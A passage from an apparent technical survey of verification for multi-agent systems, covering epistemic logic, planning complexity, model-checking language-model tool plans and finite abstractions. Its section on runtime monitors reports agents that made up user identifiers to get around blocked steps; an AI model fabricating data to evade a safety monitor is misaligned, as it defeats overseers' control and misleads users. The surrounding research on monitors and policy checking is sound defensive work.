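Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels of "everyone knows", but a finite set of axioms is enough for it too. One axiom states that if φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. Conversely, an induction rule lets us infer φ → Cψ from a proof of φ → E(ψ ∧ φ). This system proves every valid sentence, and satisfiable sentences still have finite models of exponential size.

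Logicians call this weak completeness. Strong completeness would also require a proof whenever a conclusion follows from infinitely many premises, which is impossible with common knowledge. The premises Ep, E²p, E³p and so on together imply Cp, but a proof can use only finitely many of them, say those up to Eᵏp, and these don't imply Cp. In the muddy children puzzle with k + 1 muddy children, for example, these premises are all true before the father speaks, but Cp is false.

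S5ₙ without common knowledge is strongly complete if infinite structures are allowed, but not if structures must be finite. For example, an infinite list of premises might say that the agent thinks it possible that p₁, that p₂ but not p₁, that p₃ but neither p₁ nor p₂, and so on. Each possibility requires a different world, so a finite structure can satisfy any finite number of these premises but not all of them. Compactness therefore fails over finite structures, as it does for first-order logic. An agent that stores finitely many sentences doesn't need strong completeness, because it can join them into one sentence with "and".

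The table compares how much computation the two approaches require. It includes distributed knowledge, which is what a group could work out by pooling its information. At world s in the tag-reader example, robot 1 can rule out that its reader's report arrived, and robot 2 can rule out that none was sent. Together they know that the report was lost, though neither knows this alone.

| Logic | Satisfiability of a sentence | Model checking, with all worlds listed |
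|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, one agent | NP-complete | Structure size × formula length |
| Knowledge, several agents | PSPACE-complete | Structure size × formula length |
| With distributed knowledge, several agents | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial |
| With common knowledge, several agents | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

Current work on model checking continues to add operators. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines individual, common and distributed knowledge with statements about what a group of agents can achieve by choosing a suitable strategy.

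### What quantifiers cost

Propositional formulas can't distinguish between knowing that the vase is somewhere and knowing where it is. First-order logic with knowledge operators can:

- K₁∃y At(vase, y): robot 1 knows that the vase is somewhere.
- ∃y K₁At(vase, y): there is a place where robot 1 knows the vase to be.

The standard definition assumes the same objects exist at every world. This is awkward for a robot that doesn't know how many crates there are. One remedy is to use a longer list of objects shared by all worlds, with a label Exists(x) that can differ between them.

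Adding a knowledge operator to a decidable fragment usually makes it undecidable. For example, first-order logic with only unary relations is decidable, but adding a knowledge operator for even one agent makes it undecidable. This happens because whether Fragile(x) holds now depends on the world as well as the object, so a unary relation behaves like a binary one. Worlds and objects can serve as the rows and columns of a grid that records the run of a Turing machine, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

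These logics still have complete proof systems, but common knowledge takes those away too, because it makes it possible to state that the domain is finite. Let Counted(x) mean that a stocktake has reached object x, and let F join these three claims with "and":

1. ∀x ¬Counted(x). At the actual world the stocktake hasn't started.
2. C ∀x ∀y ((x ≠ y ∧ ¬Counted(x) ∧ ¬Counted(y)) → E(¬Counted(x) ∨ ¬Counted(y))). Following a single link never adds two objects to the count.
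3. ¬C¬∀x Counted(x). Some chain of links leads to a world where the count is complete.

A chain has finitely many links and each adds at most one object, so F can be true only if the domain is finite. Conversely, for any finite domain we can build a chain of worlds that counts the objects one at a time, with links alternating between two agents. So if a first-order sentence φ contains neither Counted nor knowledge operators, F → φ is valid exactly when φ is true in every finite structure. A machine that listed the valid sentences of this logic would also list the finitely valid first-order sentences, which is impossible by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Frank Wolter proved in 2000 that the valid sentences can't be listed even if the only first-order ingredients are names and the equality sign.

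Most known decidable fragments are monodic, meaning that a knowledge operator applies only to formulas with at most one free variable. For example, "Robot 1 knows of every fragile item that it is fragile", ∀x (Fragile(x) → K₁Fragile(x)), is monodic. "Robot 1 knows where every item is", ∀x ∃y K₁At(x, y), isn't monodic because K₁ applies to At(x, y), which has two free variables. If the places are fixed, an author can avoid the second variable by using a unary relation for each place, as in ∀x (K₁AtDock(x) ∨ K₁AtShelf(x)).

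The monodic versions of the two-variable and guarded fragments are decidable, even with common knowledge. But this result excludes counting and names that refer to different objects at different worlds, such as "the crate nearest the door". *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (Artale, Hampson and colleagues, 2025) covers logics with such features. It shows that with several agents and the same objects at every world, validity remains decidable for monodic C², the two-variable logic with counting, and for the monodic guarded fragment. Validity is coNEXPTIME-complete for monodic C² (coNEXPTIME is the class of problems whose complements are in NEXPTIME) and 2EXPTIME-complete for the monodic guarded fragment.

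Two extensions that a verifier might want would make reasoning undecidable. The first is to assume premises that hold at every world, as the layout rules usually do because all the robots take them for granted. Artale and colleagues prove that with two or more agents, the question of what follows from such premises is undecidable. The second is to add an operator for chains of links, the form that common knowledge takes. They show that when this operator is added to a basic logic without the axioms of knowledge and introspection, no algorithm can list the valid sentences. An author who wants a decidable monodic language with a common domain therefore has to choose between common knowledge and the combination of counting and shifting names.

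If the verifier has a complete list of the objects, it can in principle avoid the problem by expanding the quantifiers into propositional formulas, as in bounded model checking, though these formulas can be extremely long. Limiting how many objects an agent's beliefs may concern at once can also help, sometimes even when the domain is infinite.

### Agents that reason imperfectly

All these logics describe reasoners who know everything that follows from what they know, an idealisation called logical omniscience. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can meet this standard for first-order consequences over finite structures. Even in propositional logic, recognising tautologies is coNP-complete. The axioms are therefore false of every real robot if Kᵢφ means that the robot's software has concluded φ.

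Fagin and colleagues accept that nobody can hope to build logically omniscient robots. In their analysis of systems, a designer ascribes knowledge from outside to each component, even a wire, according to the information available to it. Negative results are still informative on this reading. If Kᵢφ is false, there is a possible world where the robot has exactly the same information and φ is false, so no software could reliably tell that φ is true. But if Kᵢφ is true, the robot may still fail to work out φ.

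The difference matters most when agents draw conclusions from each other's failure to work something out. Suppose only child 2 is muddy but, after the father's announcement, is too slow to work this out and answers "no". Child 1 sees mud only on child 2 and takes the "no" to mean that child 2 sees another muddy forehead, which must be child 1's own. Child 3 reasons the same way, and both wrongly announce that they are muddy. A robot that updates its beliefs by deleting worlds makes the same mistake whenever another robot has the information but runs out of time to draw the conclusion.

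Several logics of limited belief drop the assumption of perfect reasoning:

- In syntactic approaches, such as Kurt Konolige's, an agent believes the sentences on a list, or those it can derive from the list with a limited set of rules.
- In awareness logic, which Fagin and Halpern introduced, an agent explicitly believes φ only if φ is true at every world it considers possible and the agent is also aware of φ.
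- Veikko Rantala's impossible worlds let an agent consider worlds where a sentence and its negation are both true.
- In the algorithmic knowledge of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, an agent knows φ if its own algorithm answers "yes" when asked about φ.

They solve the problem, but each requires the verifier to specify something more about the agent. The verifier can choose the list, the awareness set or the impossible worlds to fit almost any behaviour, so these explain little unless they correspond to something in the software. Algorithmic knowledge has an advantage because the robot contains an algorithm that the verifier can run.

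If the structure is small enough to list, the verifier can run the algorithm on the robot's information at every world and compare the answer with Kᵢφ. If the answer is "yes" but Kᵢφ is false, the robot has concluded φ without enough information. If Kᵢφ is true but the answer isn't "yes", the robot has enough information but isn't using it, so other robots shouldn't treat its silence as evidence that Kᵢφ is false.

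## Checking an agent's plans

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to bring about a goal. Someone checking a robot's plans can ask four questions, which range from easy to undecidable:

| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Does this plan work from this state? | Polynomial in the length of the plan |
| Does any plan work, given a full list of possible actions? | PSPACE-complete |
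| Does any plan work, given rules for actions written with variables? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Does this planning program work in every finite warehouse? | Undecidable |

### A plan with five steps

Most planning research describes actions in the style of STRIPS, a planner from 1971. A state is the set of facts that are currently true, and all other facts count as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Three kinds of action are enough for the warehouse robot:

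- Drive(y, z) requires RobotAt(y) and Link(y, z). It adds RobotAt(z) and deletes RobotAt(y).
- Pick(x, y) requires RobotAt(y), At(x, y) and GripperFree. It adds Holding(x) and deletes At(x, y) and GripperFree.
- Drop(x, y) requires RobotAt(y) and Holding(x). It adds At(x, y) and GripperFree and deletes Holding(x).

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a valid plan, in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Suppose the robot is at the dock of the small warehouse from the first section, with its gripper free. It has to put the crate on the shelf and return to the aisle.

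| Step | Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick(crate, dock) | True | Holding(crate) | At(crate, dock), GripperFree |
| 2 | Drive(dock, aisle) | True | RobotAt(aisle) | RobotAt(dock) |
| 3 | Drive(aisle, shelf) | True | RobotAt(shelf) | RobotAt(aisle) |
| 4 | Drop(crate, shelf) | True | At(crate, shelf), GripperFree | Holding(crate) |
| 5 | Drive(shelf, aisle) | Link(shelf, aisle) is false | – | – |

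The plan fails at the last step because the record contains no link out of the shelf, which is also why the exit rule was false. If somebody forgot to record the way back, adding it makes the plan valid. The checker looks up at most three facts per step and changes at most three, so checking a plan with a million steps takes only a few million operations.

A valid plan can still break a layout rule along the way. If the robot carried the vase instead of the crate, no At fact would mention the vase while it was in the gripper. The tracking rule (every fragile object is somewhere) would then be false. To ensure that the rules hold throughout, a verifier has to check them in every intermediate state.

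Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can also learn to check some plans. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* that, under a formal model of training, a transformer trained only on short plans can check long ones if every effect of an action changes the state. The network can then tell whether a fact is true by counting how often the plan has added and deleted it. Counting fails if an action can add a fact that is already true. If a robot switches a light on, switches it on again and then switches it off, the plan has added "on" twice and deleted it once, but the light is off. The theory predicts that transformers won't learn to check long plans reliably in some domains of this kind. An ordinary program avoids this problem because it stores the current state.

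### Finding out whether a plan exists

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the input lists every possible fact and action. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states. A plan with 2ⁿ or more steps must visit some state twice, and the agent can skip the steps between the two visits. The shortest plan therefore has fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

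A search can cover all plans of that length without storing any of them. To find out whether the robot can get from state S to state G in N steps, it tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether the robot can get from S to that state, and from there to G, in N/2 steps each. It checks each half the same way, and after n halvings only single steps remain. With 20 items and 50 places, 1,071 facts can change, so there are 1,071 levels of halving with about three states to store at each, which fits into half a megabyte. However, the search would take far too long, because the number of combinations to try has more than 300,000 digits.

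Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning Turing machines with limited tape into planning problems. The facts describe the symbol in each cell, the position of the head and the machine's state, and the actions carry out the machine's instructions. A plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Each planning state corresponds to one row of the grid in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, and the plan produces the rows in order.

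The problem stays hard even when the actions are simple. In Bylander's construction, each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Bylander suspected that the problem would be easier than PSPACE if actions had a single effect and a fixed limit on preconditions, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) recounts that it is still PSPACE-complete with two preconditions and one effect. With one precondition and one effect, it is NP-hard, and its exact complexity is unknown.

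If actions never delete facts, the problem is NP-complete. No useful action needs repeating, so the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. Bylander also found a case that can be solved in polynomial time, in which each action has one effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. A planner can then make facts true first and delete the unwanted ones afterwards. The warehouse robot fits neither case, because driving makes one fact true and another false.

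### Very long plans

Checking a plan is easy relative to its length, but the plan itself may be enormous. Suppose a corridor has a row of security gates, all closed. Gate 1 can open or close at any time. Any other gate can move only while the gate just before it is open and all earlier gates are closed. The goal is to have only the last gate open. With three gates, the shortest plan has seven moves:

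open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, open 1, close 2, close 1

Before the last of n gates can move, gate n − 1 must be the only open gate in front of it. Reaching that position is the same puzzle with one gate fewer, and after the last gate opens, the robot has to undo all those moves. Each extra gate therefore doubles the length of the plan and adds one move, so n gates take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 40 gates there are only 80 possible actions, but the shortest plan has about 1.1 trillion moves and would take about 35,000 years at one move a second. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) analyses this family of problems in terms of abstract variables.

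A planner can write this plan compactly with macros, which are named subplans that can call one another. The macro "open gate i" consists of "open gate i − 1", one move of gate i, and "close gate i − 1". The macro for closing gate i is the same except that gate i moves the other way. Eighty macros are enough for 40 gates, and a verifier can check each macro once, starting with gate 1, instead of checking a trillion moves. The algorithm in *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* finds macros for such problems in polynomial time. But *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) proves that macros can't always make long plans compact.

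### What a length bound adds

Planners can use SAT solvers the way bounded model checkers do, searching for a path to the goal instead of a path to a violation. To prove that no plan exists, they need a completeness threshold, which here is an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan. The diameter and the recurrence diameter are both such bounds.

A bound on plan length also helps when a plan exists. According to *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, a planner that uses the bound as its search length can skip the many unsatisfiable formulas for shorter lengths, and SAT-based planners have solved more problems this way.

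The number of states gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest plan, but usually a very loose one. Dividing the problem into parts can tighten it. Suppose a warehouse has two halls that share no robots or items, and each hall has 1,000 possible states. Together they have a million states, which gives a bound of 999,999 steps. But a plan can finish one hall before starting the other, and each needs at most 999 steps, so 1,998 are enough. Real problems rarely divide so cleanly, but the compositional method in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds* still gives bounds that are in many cases orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones. No bound makes the corridor with 40 gates easy, because its shortest plan is itself very long.

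### Actions with variables

Designers usually write a rule such as Drive(y, z) once and let it apply to all places, instead of listing every action. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete if such rules are part of the input.

A short description can now stand for very many facts. One relation with 20 arguments has 10²⁰ possible facts over ten objects, so a single state can take 10²⁰ bits. The size of a state can be exponential in the length of the description, and the number of states and the length of the shortest plan can be doubly exponential. The search by halving still works, but it needs exponential memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, because EXPSPACE contains EXPTIME, which is provably larger than P.

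Limiting the plan's length makes the problem easier. Erol and colleagues show that deciding whether there is a plan with at most k steps is only NEXPTIME-complete. Even when k is written in binary, the limit rules out plans of doubly exponential length.

For any fixed set of rules, plan existence is in PSPACE, and for some sets it is PSPACE-complete. This bound applies to a manufacturer whose robot has a fixed set of actions. The rules for Drive, Pick and Drop stay the same in every warehouse, and no relation has more than two arguments, so the number of facts grows at most with the square of the number of objects. The EXPSPACE result matters to the developer of a general planning tool, whose users can write any rules.

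All this assumes a finite list of objects. Some actions can create new objects without limit, as when a robot puts an item in a new box, that box in another new box, and so on. Whether a plan exists is then undecidable. Erol and colleagues prove this even for actions that delete nothing and have at most one precondition. A search will still find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

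### One program for every warehouse

Generalized planning is the search for one program that produces a valid plan for every instance of a problem, whatever the number of objects. An algorithm can check whether a program works on a given finite instance, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program works on all of them.

This is true even for a task as simple as moving a crate to the shelf. For any Turing machine M, we can write a planning program that counts the objects in the warehouse and then runs M for that many steps. If M hasn't halted by then, the program returns a valid plan, and otherwise it returns a useless one. The program works in every warehouse exactly when M never halts. Therefore, as with finite validity, no proof system can prove every correct program correct. Testing ever larger warehouses can only expose faulty programs.

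Programs with loops are also hard to verify in practice, because a verifier has to prove that the loops end. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) notes that existing methods can prove termination for only a small subset of the generalized plans that do terminate. Earlier work on full correctness covered restricted cases, such as deliveries with a single vehicle.

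Stein and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write both the planning program and a proof of its correctness in Lean. The theorem states that for every instance satisfying given constraints, the program returns a plan that reaches the goal using only applicable actions. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 standard benchmark domains. In one domain, Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate, where he has to tighten all the loose nuts. He can pick up spanners along the path, but each works only once. A correct program has him pick up every spanner and use a different one for each nut.

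Because Lean checks the proof, nobody has to trust the language model. But a person still has to specify which instances the theorem covers. If the constraints for Spanner allowed more nuts than spanners, some instances would have no solution and the theorem would be false. The undecidability result only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so it doesn't conflict with the success on 12 domains.

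### Plans about what others know

Sometimes the goal concerns what the agents know. An operator may want robot 1 to find out where the vase is, or may want each robot to know that the other has received a warning. In epistemic planning, a state is a Kripke structure, and actions include private messages and observations as well as physical moves. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that the existence of a plan is undecidable in general. *Complexity Study of Knowledge and Public Observation* (Ghosh, 2024) states that the problem is already undecidable with three agents.

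Ordinary planning with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, but epistemic planning has no such limit. Suppose robot 1 sends robot 2 a warning over an unreliable network. Robot 2 confirms that it received the warning, robot 1 confirms that it received the confirmation, and so on. Each message adds another level of "robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows that …", although the physical facts never change. Epistemic planning is undecidable because the structures that represent this knowledge can grow large enough to encode the tape of a Turing machine. Having infinitely many states doesn't always make a problem undecidable.

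A verifier can still check a given plan by applying its actions one at a time. As the previous section noted, finding out what agents know after a given list of events is PSPACE-complete. The undecidable problem is whether some list of events, of any length, achieves the goal.

Several restrictions make plan existence decidable again:

- With a single agent, a state is determined by the actual facts and the set of combinations of facts that the agent considers possible. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ such combinations, so the number of states is finite.
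- If all actions are public announcements, worlds can only disappear. Starting from 100 worlds, at most 99 announcements can change anything.
- If the preconditions of events mention only physical facts and not knowledge, the problem is decidable even with private events.

Ghosh studies another restriction, in which agents learn only by watching public events. Each world comes with a pattern of events that the agents expect there, and they discard a world when what they see no longer fits its pattern. For example, robot 2 may know that robot 1 will keep turning left if it needs to charge and right if it has a delivery. Robot 2 can then tell which is the case after seeing one turn. Deciding whether some sequence of public events produces the desired knowledge is PSPACE-complete in this setting, as is ordinary planning.

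### Plans written by language models

Language models now write plans that call software tools, for example to send a message or disconnect a computer from a network. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that model-checks such plans before any tool runs. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes its plan as a short Python program and an interpreter checks security rules at each tool call.

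CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite transition system and checks it in these steps:

1. Each tool call becomes a state, and the transitions follow the order of the program.
2. An "if" becomes a free choice between two branches, and a loop becomes a free choice between going round again and leaving.
3. Labels on each state record which tool the program calls there, which tools it has called before and whether the data it passes on comes from a trusted source.
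4. The model checker nuXmv evaluates policies written in CTL.
5. If a policy fails, the language model receives the counterexample and rewrites the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the model runs out of attempts.

One test scenario is a security team's response to an alert. The correct plan confirms which computer is affected, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the computer and resolves the ticket. One policy requires every ticket to be resolved or escalated eventually:

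AG (CreateTicket → AF (Resolve ∨ Escalate))

If the plan leaves out its last step, the model checker finds a run that ends with the ticket still open. A rule that checks only the current tool call can't detect this, because no single call is wrong.

The transition system ignores the conditions of branches, so it can contain runs that are impossible in the program. For example, a plan might request approval if the computer is important and later isolate it under the same condition. CaMeLoT considers a run that skips the approval but not the isolation, and rejects the plan even though it is safe. The transition system covers every real run, but the extra runs cause false alarms like this one. If a policy requires something to remain possible, the extra runs can instead make CaMeLoT accept a plan that violates it, because a tool call can be reachable in the transition system even if its condition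 is never true in the program.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested how far the advance check could reproduce CaMeL's decisions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools. CTL policies fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools with side effects. The others depend on information available only while the plan runs. On the benchmark's 97 tasks, 22 plans passed both systems but didn't do what the user asked. Of the other 75 plans, the two systems agreed on 59, passing 42 and blocking 17. Most of the disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked plans based on runtime information, such as who can read a file.

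For the security scenario, they wrote seven unsafe variants of the correct plan, each breaking a different policy. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison is little evidence about CaMeL, since most of the policies were designed to go beyond what it can express. But it does show that temporal policies can catch steps in the wrong order and missing final steps.

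The 22 unsuccessful plans came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger models would probably produce fewer. They also show that a plan can obey a policy without reaching its goal, so CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request, such as sending a certain message. The language model selects from a fixed set of requirement types and ordinary code writes the formulas, which avoids some translation errors. This method identified exactly the right set of required state-changing actions for 85 of the 97 tasks.

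### Which questions these tools answer

CaMeLoT can partly check whether a given plan works. Because it treats tools as black boxes, it can check that the robot calls Drive before Drop, but not that the link it would drive along exists. Finding the fault in the five-step plan would require a description of each tool's preconditions and effects, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work. The check concerns only the order of calls and the sources of data, but it covers every result the tools might return and any number of loop iterations. In this respect it resembles a proof about all instances.

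Checking the plans a language model proposes doesn't determine whether a compliant plan exists. If the model runs out of attempts, there may be no compliant plan, or the model may have failed to find one. To tell which, a verifier would need a description of what the tools do and a planner with a proven bound on plan length.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents. None demonstrated model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as software projects that may take hundreds of actions. Existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions. The survey attributes this limit to the number of states, which grows quickly with the length of the plan and the number of facts to track.

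Long tasks are difficult to check because the effects of actions are often uncertain, and because most deployed agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Such an agent has no complete plan to check in advance. Length alone can't be the obstacle, since checking a fixed list of several hundred actions takes almost no time if the effects are known. One tool in the survey checked workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

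Runtime monitors can check each action as the agent proposes it, but Dantas and colleagues find that the monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often made up user identifiers to get around the blocked step. The study used two fairly small open-weight models and nobody has replicated its figures, so the percentages may not apply to stronger agents. Monitors also can't enforce every policy. A monitor can stop an agent from isolating a computer before approval, but it can't ensure that the agent eventually resolves a ticket, because the agent might still do so at any point before the run ends.

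## Replacing a very large domain by a small one

Many of the methods in the last three sections fail when a system has too many states. A verifier can then look for a finite abstraction, a smaller system that satisfies the same specifications as the large or infinite original. Whether one exists depends largely on how much the specification and the agents' programs depend on individual objects.

### Merging identical crates

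Suppose there are 20 crates, each at the dock or on the shelf, and in each step the robot moves one crate from one place to the other. This system has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million. If the specification names no particular crate and its only basic fact is DockEmpty, the verifier can use a smaller system that records just the number of crates at the dock. The smaller system has 21 states, numbered 0 to 20, and each step changes the number by one.

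Both systems satisfy the same CTL formulas because there is a bisimulation between them. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems that meets these conditions:

1. The initial states are related.
2. Related states agree on every basic fact in the specification.
3. If s and s′ are related and s can move to t, then s′ can move to some t′ related to t.
4. If s and s′ are related and s′ can move to t′, then s can move to some t related to t′.

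Here we relate each arrangement of crates to the number of crates at the dock. In both systems, DockEmpty is true exactly when that number is 0. When the robot moves a crate, the number changes by one, and the small system allows that change. Conversely, if the small system moves from k to k − 1, then k is at least 1, so there is a crate at the dock for the robot to move. If it moves from k to k + 1, there is still a crate on the shelf for the robot to move to the dock.

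A bisimulation lets us match any run of one system, step by step, with a run of the other so that the states at each step are related. If ψ has the same truth value at related states, so do EF ψ, AG ψ and the other CTL formulas built from ψ. Related states satisfy the same basic facts, so by induction they satisfy the same CTL formulas. For formulas about knowledge, the bisimulation must also match each agent's links between states that the agent cannot distinguish.

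If the specification mentions crate 7, the verifier has to track that crate separately, which takes 40 states. Even if the specification names no crate, merging all the states where the dock isn't empty would lose a distinction that a CTL formula can express. With one crate at the dock, the robot can empty the dock in the next step, but with two it can't.

### Infinitely many objects, but few at a time

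Suppose a loading bay holds at most two items, each with its own serial number, and there are infinitely many possible serial numbers. Any item may arrive if there is room, and any item in the bay may leave. The system has infinitely many states, but they fall into only a few kinds.

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2014), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, study agents that work on a shared database and may each hold a private one. Actions take objects as parameters, as in Arrive(x). The specification language, FO-CTLK, combines CTL with knowledge, common knowledge and first-order quantifiers that range over the objects in the current state. Checking such specifications is undecidable in general, because a database that can grow without limit can hold the tape of any Turing machine. It becomes decidable if the system meets two conditions:

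- It is bounded: for some number b, no reachable state contains more than b different objects.
- It is uniform: if the system can make a move, then consistently renaming the objects in the two states and in the action gives another possible move, as long as the new starting state is reachable and the constants keep their names.

The main theorem gives the size of the abstraction. Let c be the number of constants, including all objects in the initial state, v the number of variables in the specification, and p the largest total number of parameters that the agents' actions can have in one step.

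If a system over an infinite domain is uniform and has at most b objects in any reachable state, it satisfies an FO-CTLK specification exactly when its abstraction over a large enough finite domain does. The finite domain is large enough if it contains all the constants and has at least 2b + c + max(v, p) objects.

To build the abstraction, the verifier runs the same program with the finite domain in place of the infinite one. In the loading bay, b is 2, there are no constants, and each action has one parameter. Five serial numbers are enough to check the requirement that every item in the bay can eventually leave, AG ∀x (InBay(x) → EF ¬InBay(x)). The bay can then hold zero, one or two of the five items, which makes 16 states.

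The proof relates two states if renaming the objects turns one into the other. When the original system moves from s to t, the abstraction must have a matching move. The two states together contain at most 2b objects, and the action may mention p more, so the finite domain is large enough to have a separate stand-in for each. Uniformity guarantees that the renamed move is possible. The domain size must also allow for v because a variable can keep referring to an object that has left the current state.

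Checking a finite system of this kind is EXPSPACE-complete when the input is the rules and the specification, for much the same reason that planning with variables is. If the relations and action types are fixed, the number of states is singly instead of doubly exponential.

### Why both conditions matter

A uniform system without a bound can still simulate a Turing machine. A robot could print new labels and link each one to the previous one, using the chain of labels as the tape. The robot's rules don't need to depend on which labels it prints.

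*Verification of Non-Uniform and Unbounded Artifact-Centric Systems* (2014) points out that a bound isn't enough either. If actions can add and subtract 1, a state with two numbers and a program location can describe a two-counter machine, and Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can simulate any Turing machine. Arithmetic breaks uniformity because it depends on which numbers are present. For example, a display that counts up by 1 can move from 1 to 2, but not from 1 to 4.

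Belardinelli and colleagues use a similar counter to show that two systems can be bisimilar in the ordinary sense and still satisfy different first-order specifications. One counter shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and another alternates between 1 and 2. Both change their number at every step, so each step of one matches a step of the other up to renaming. But only the first satisfies the specification that no number reappears after it has been replaced.

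Uniformity is easy to guarantee. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a program is uniform if its actions have first-order preconditions and effects and it uses no functions such as +1. A designer can enforce the bound by blocking any action that would exceed it. Belardinelli and colleagues leave open whether a condition weaker than uniformity would be enough.

Their test case is a purchasing process with a customer, a manufacturer and a supplier, where order numbers can be any strings. They checked four specifications by hand on a finite abstraction. The manufacturer always knows that each order for materials matches a customer's order, and two secrecy specifications about budgets and costs also hold. The fourth specification, that the customer can always eventually learn that the order has shipped, does not hold.

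The size of the abstract domain depends on how many objects are present at once. A loading bay that handles a million items over its lifetime, two at a time, needs an abstract domain of only five elements. A warehouse that holds a million items at once would need more than two million elements, so the theorem gives it no advantage.

### Agents with bounded beliefs

An agent can be uncertain about many objects even when few are present. In *Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi therefore bound what the agent thinks may be true. They use the situation calculus, a first-order language in which each situation results from a sequence of actions. A theory is e-bounded if, in every situation the agent can reach, the number of basic facts the agent considers possible stays below a fixed number.

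This bound applies to the number of facts, which can be far smaller than the number of possible worlds. The robot that has lost track of 20 items, each in one of 10 places, considers 10²⁰ worlds possible, but those worlds are built from only 200 facts of the form At(x, y).

De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a hunter who visits one dungeon after another, each with 64 squares and one monster. On arrival, the hunter thinks the monster may be on any of 63 squares, and smelling it nearby narrows down the possibilities. The hunter forgets each dungeon on entering the next, so the theory is e-bounded even though the hunter may visit infinitely many dungeons.

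They prove that verification is decidable for e-bounded theories, even if the description of the initial situation is incomplete. The specifications can combine knowledge, first-order quantifiers and μ-calculus fixed points, but a quantified variable can't refer to an object in one situation and then again in a later one. A designer can partly get around this restriction by storing the object in a special relation. The proof again replaces the infinite domain with a finite one, but each abstract state now includes a set of possible worlds, so the finite system can be enormous.

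E-boundedness doesn't always need to be checked directly. De Giacomo and colleagues show that it holds if the agent's initial beliefs are e-bounded and the rules for how the world changes preserve boundedness. The rules do so, for example, if no action makes more facts true than it makes false, or if facts expire unless the agent reconfirms them.

### Any number of identical robots

So far the number of agents has been fixed. Parameterised verification means checking whether a requirement holds for every number of agents running the same program. One approach is to find a cut-off, a number such that correctness up to that number implies correctness for every larger one. The small-scope hypothesis is a similar claim about small cases, but a cut-off is proved.

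Suppose every robot has the same six local states, one of which is Stuck. All robots start in Waiting and move one at a time. Some moves require another robot to be in a particular state. For instance, a robot may start loading only while another is holding the door. Six is a cut-off for the requirement that no robot ever enters Stuck.

To prove this, take a run with any number of robots in which some robot gets stuck. For each local state that occurs in the run, copy the first robot to enter it. The copy repeats that robot's moves until it enters the state, then stops. The copy for Waiting never moves. There are at most six copies, and they make their moves in the original order. If several copies repeat the same move, they do so one after another.

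Whenever a copy needs another robot to be in state r, some robot was in r at that moment of the original run. The copy for r has therefore already reached r, and it stays there. So every copy can make its moves, and the copy for Stuck reaches Stuck. If a fleet of any size can fail, a fleet of six can too, with idle robots added if the failure involves fewer than six. Six robots have 6⁶ = 46,656 combined states, while a thousand have about 10⁷⁷⁸.

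The argument also shows that a program for such robots can never guarantee that only one robot is in an aisle, because we can put any number of robots into any reachable state at once by making extra copies. To guarantee this, the program needs moves that a robot can make only when no other robot is in a certain state. With such moves, the proof fails, because the stopped copies could block the others.

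*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) extends cut-offs to requirements about time and knowledge, although its method doesn't yield a cut-off for every system. Another approach is to count the agents in each local state, as with the crates. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) notes that counting makes many verification problems decidable when the agents are indistinguishable. For a thousand robots with six possible local states each, counting leaves about 8 × 10¹² combinations.

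Some tasks need a minimum number of agents, so researchers also use "cut-off" for a number at or above which a task is always possible. Such a number may not exist. For example, if robots can leave the dock only in pairs, they can all leave only when their number is even. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, study how to decide whether a cut-off exists for agents that interact in pairs.

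### The limit that Apt and Kozen found

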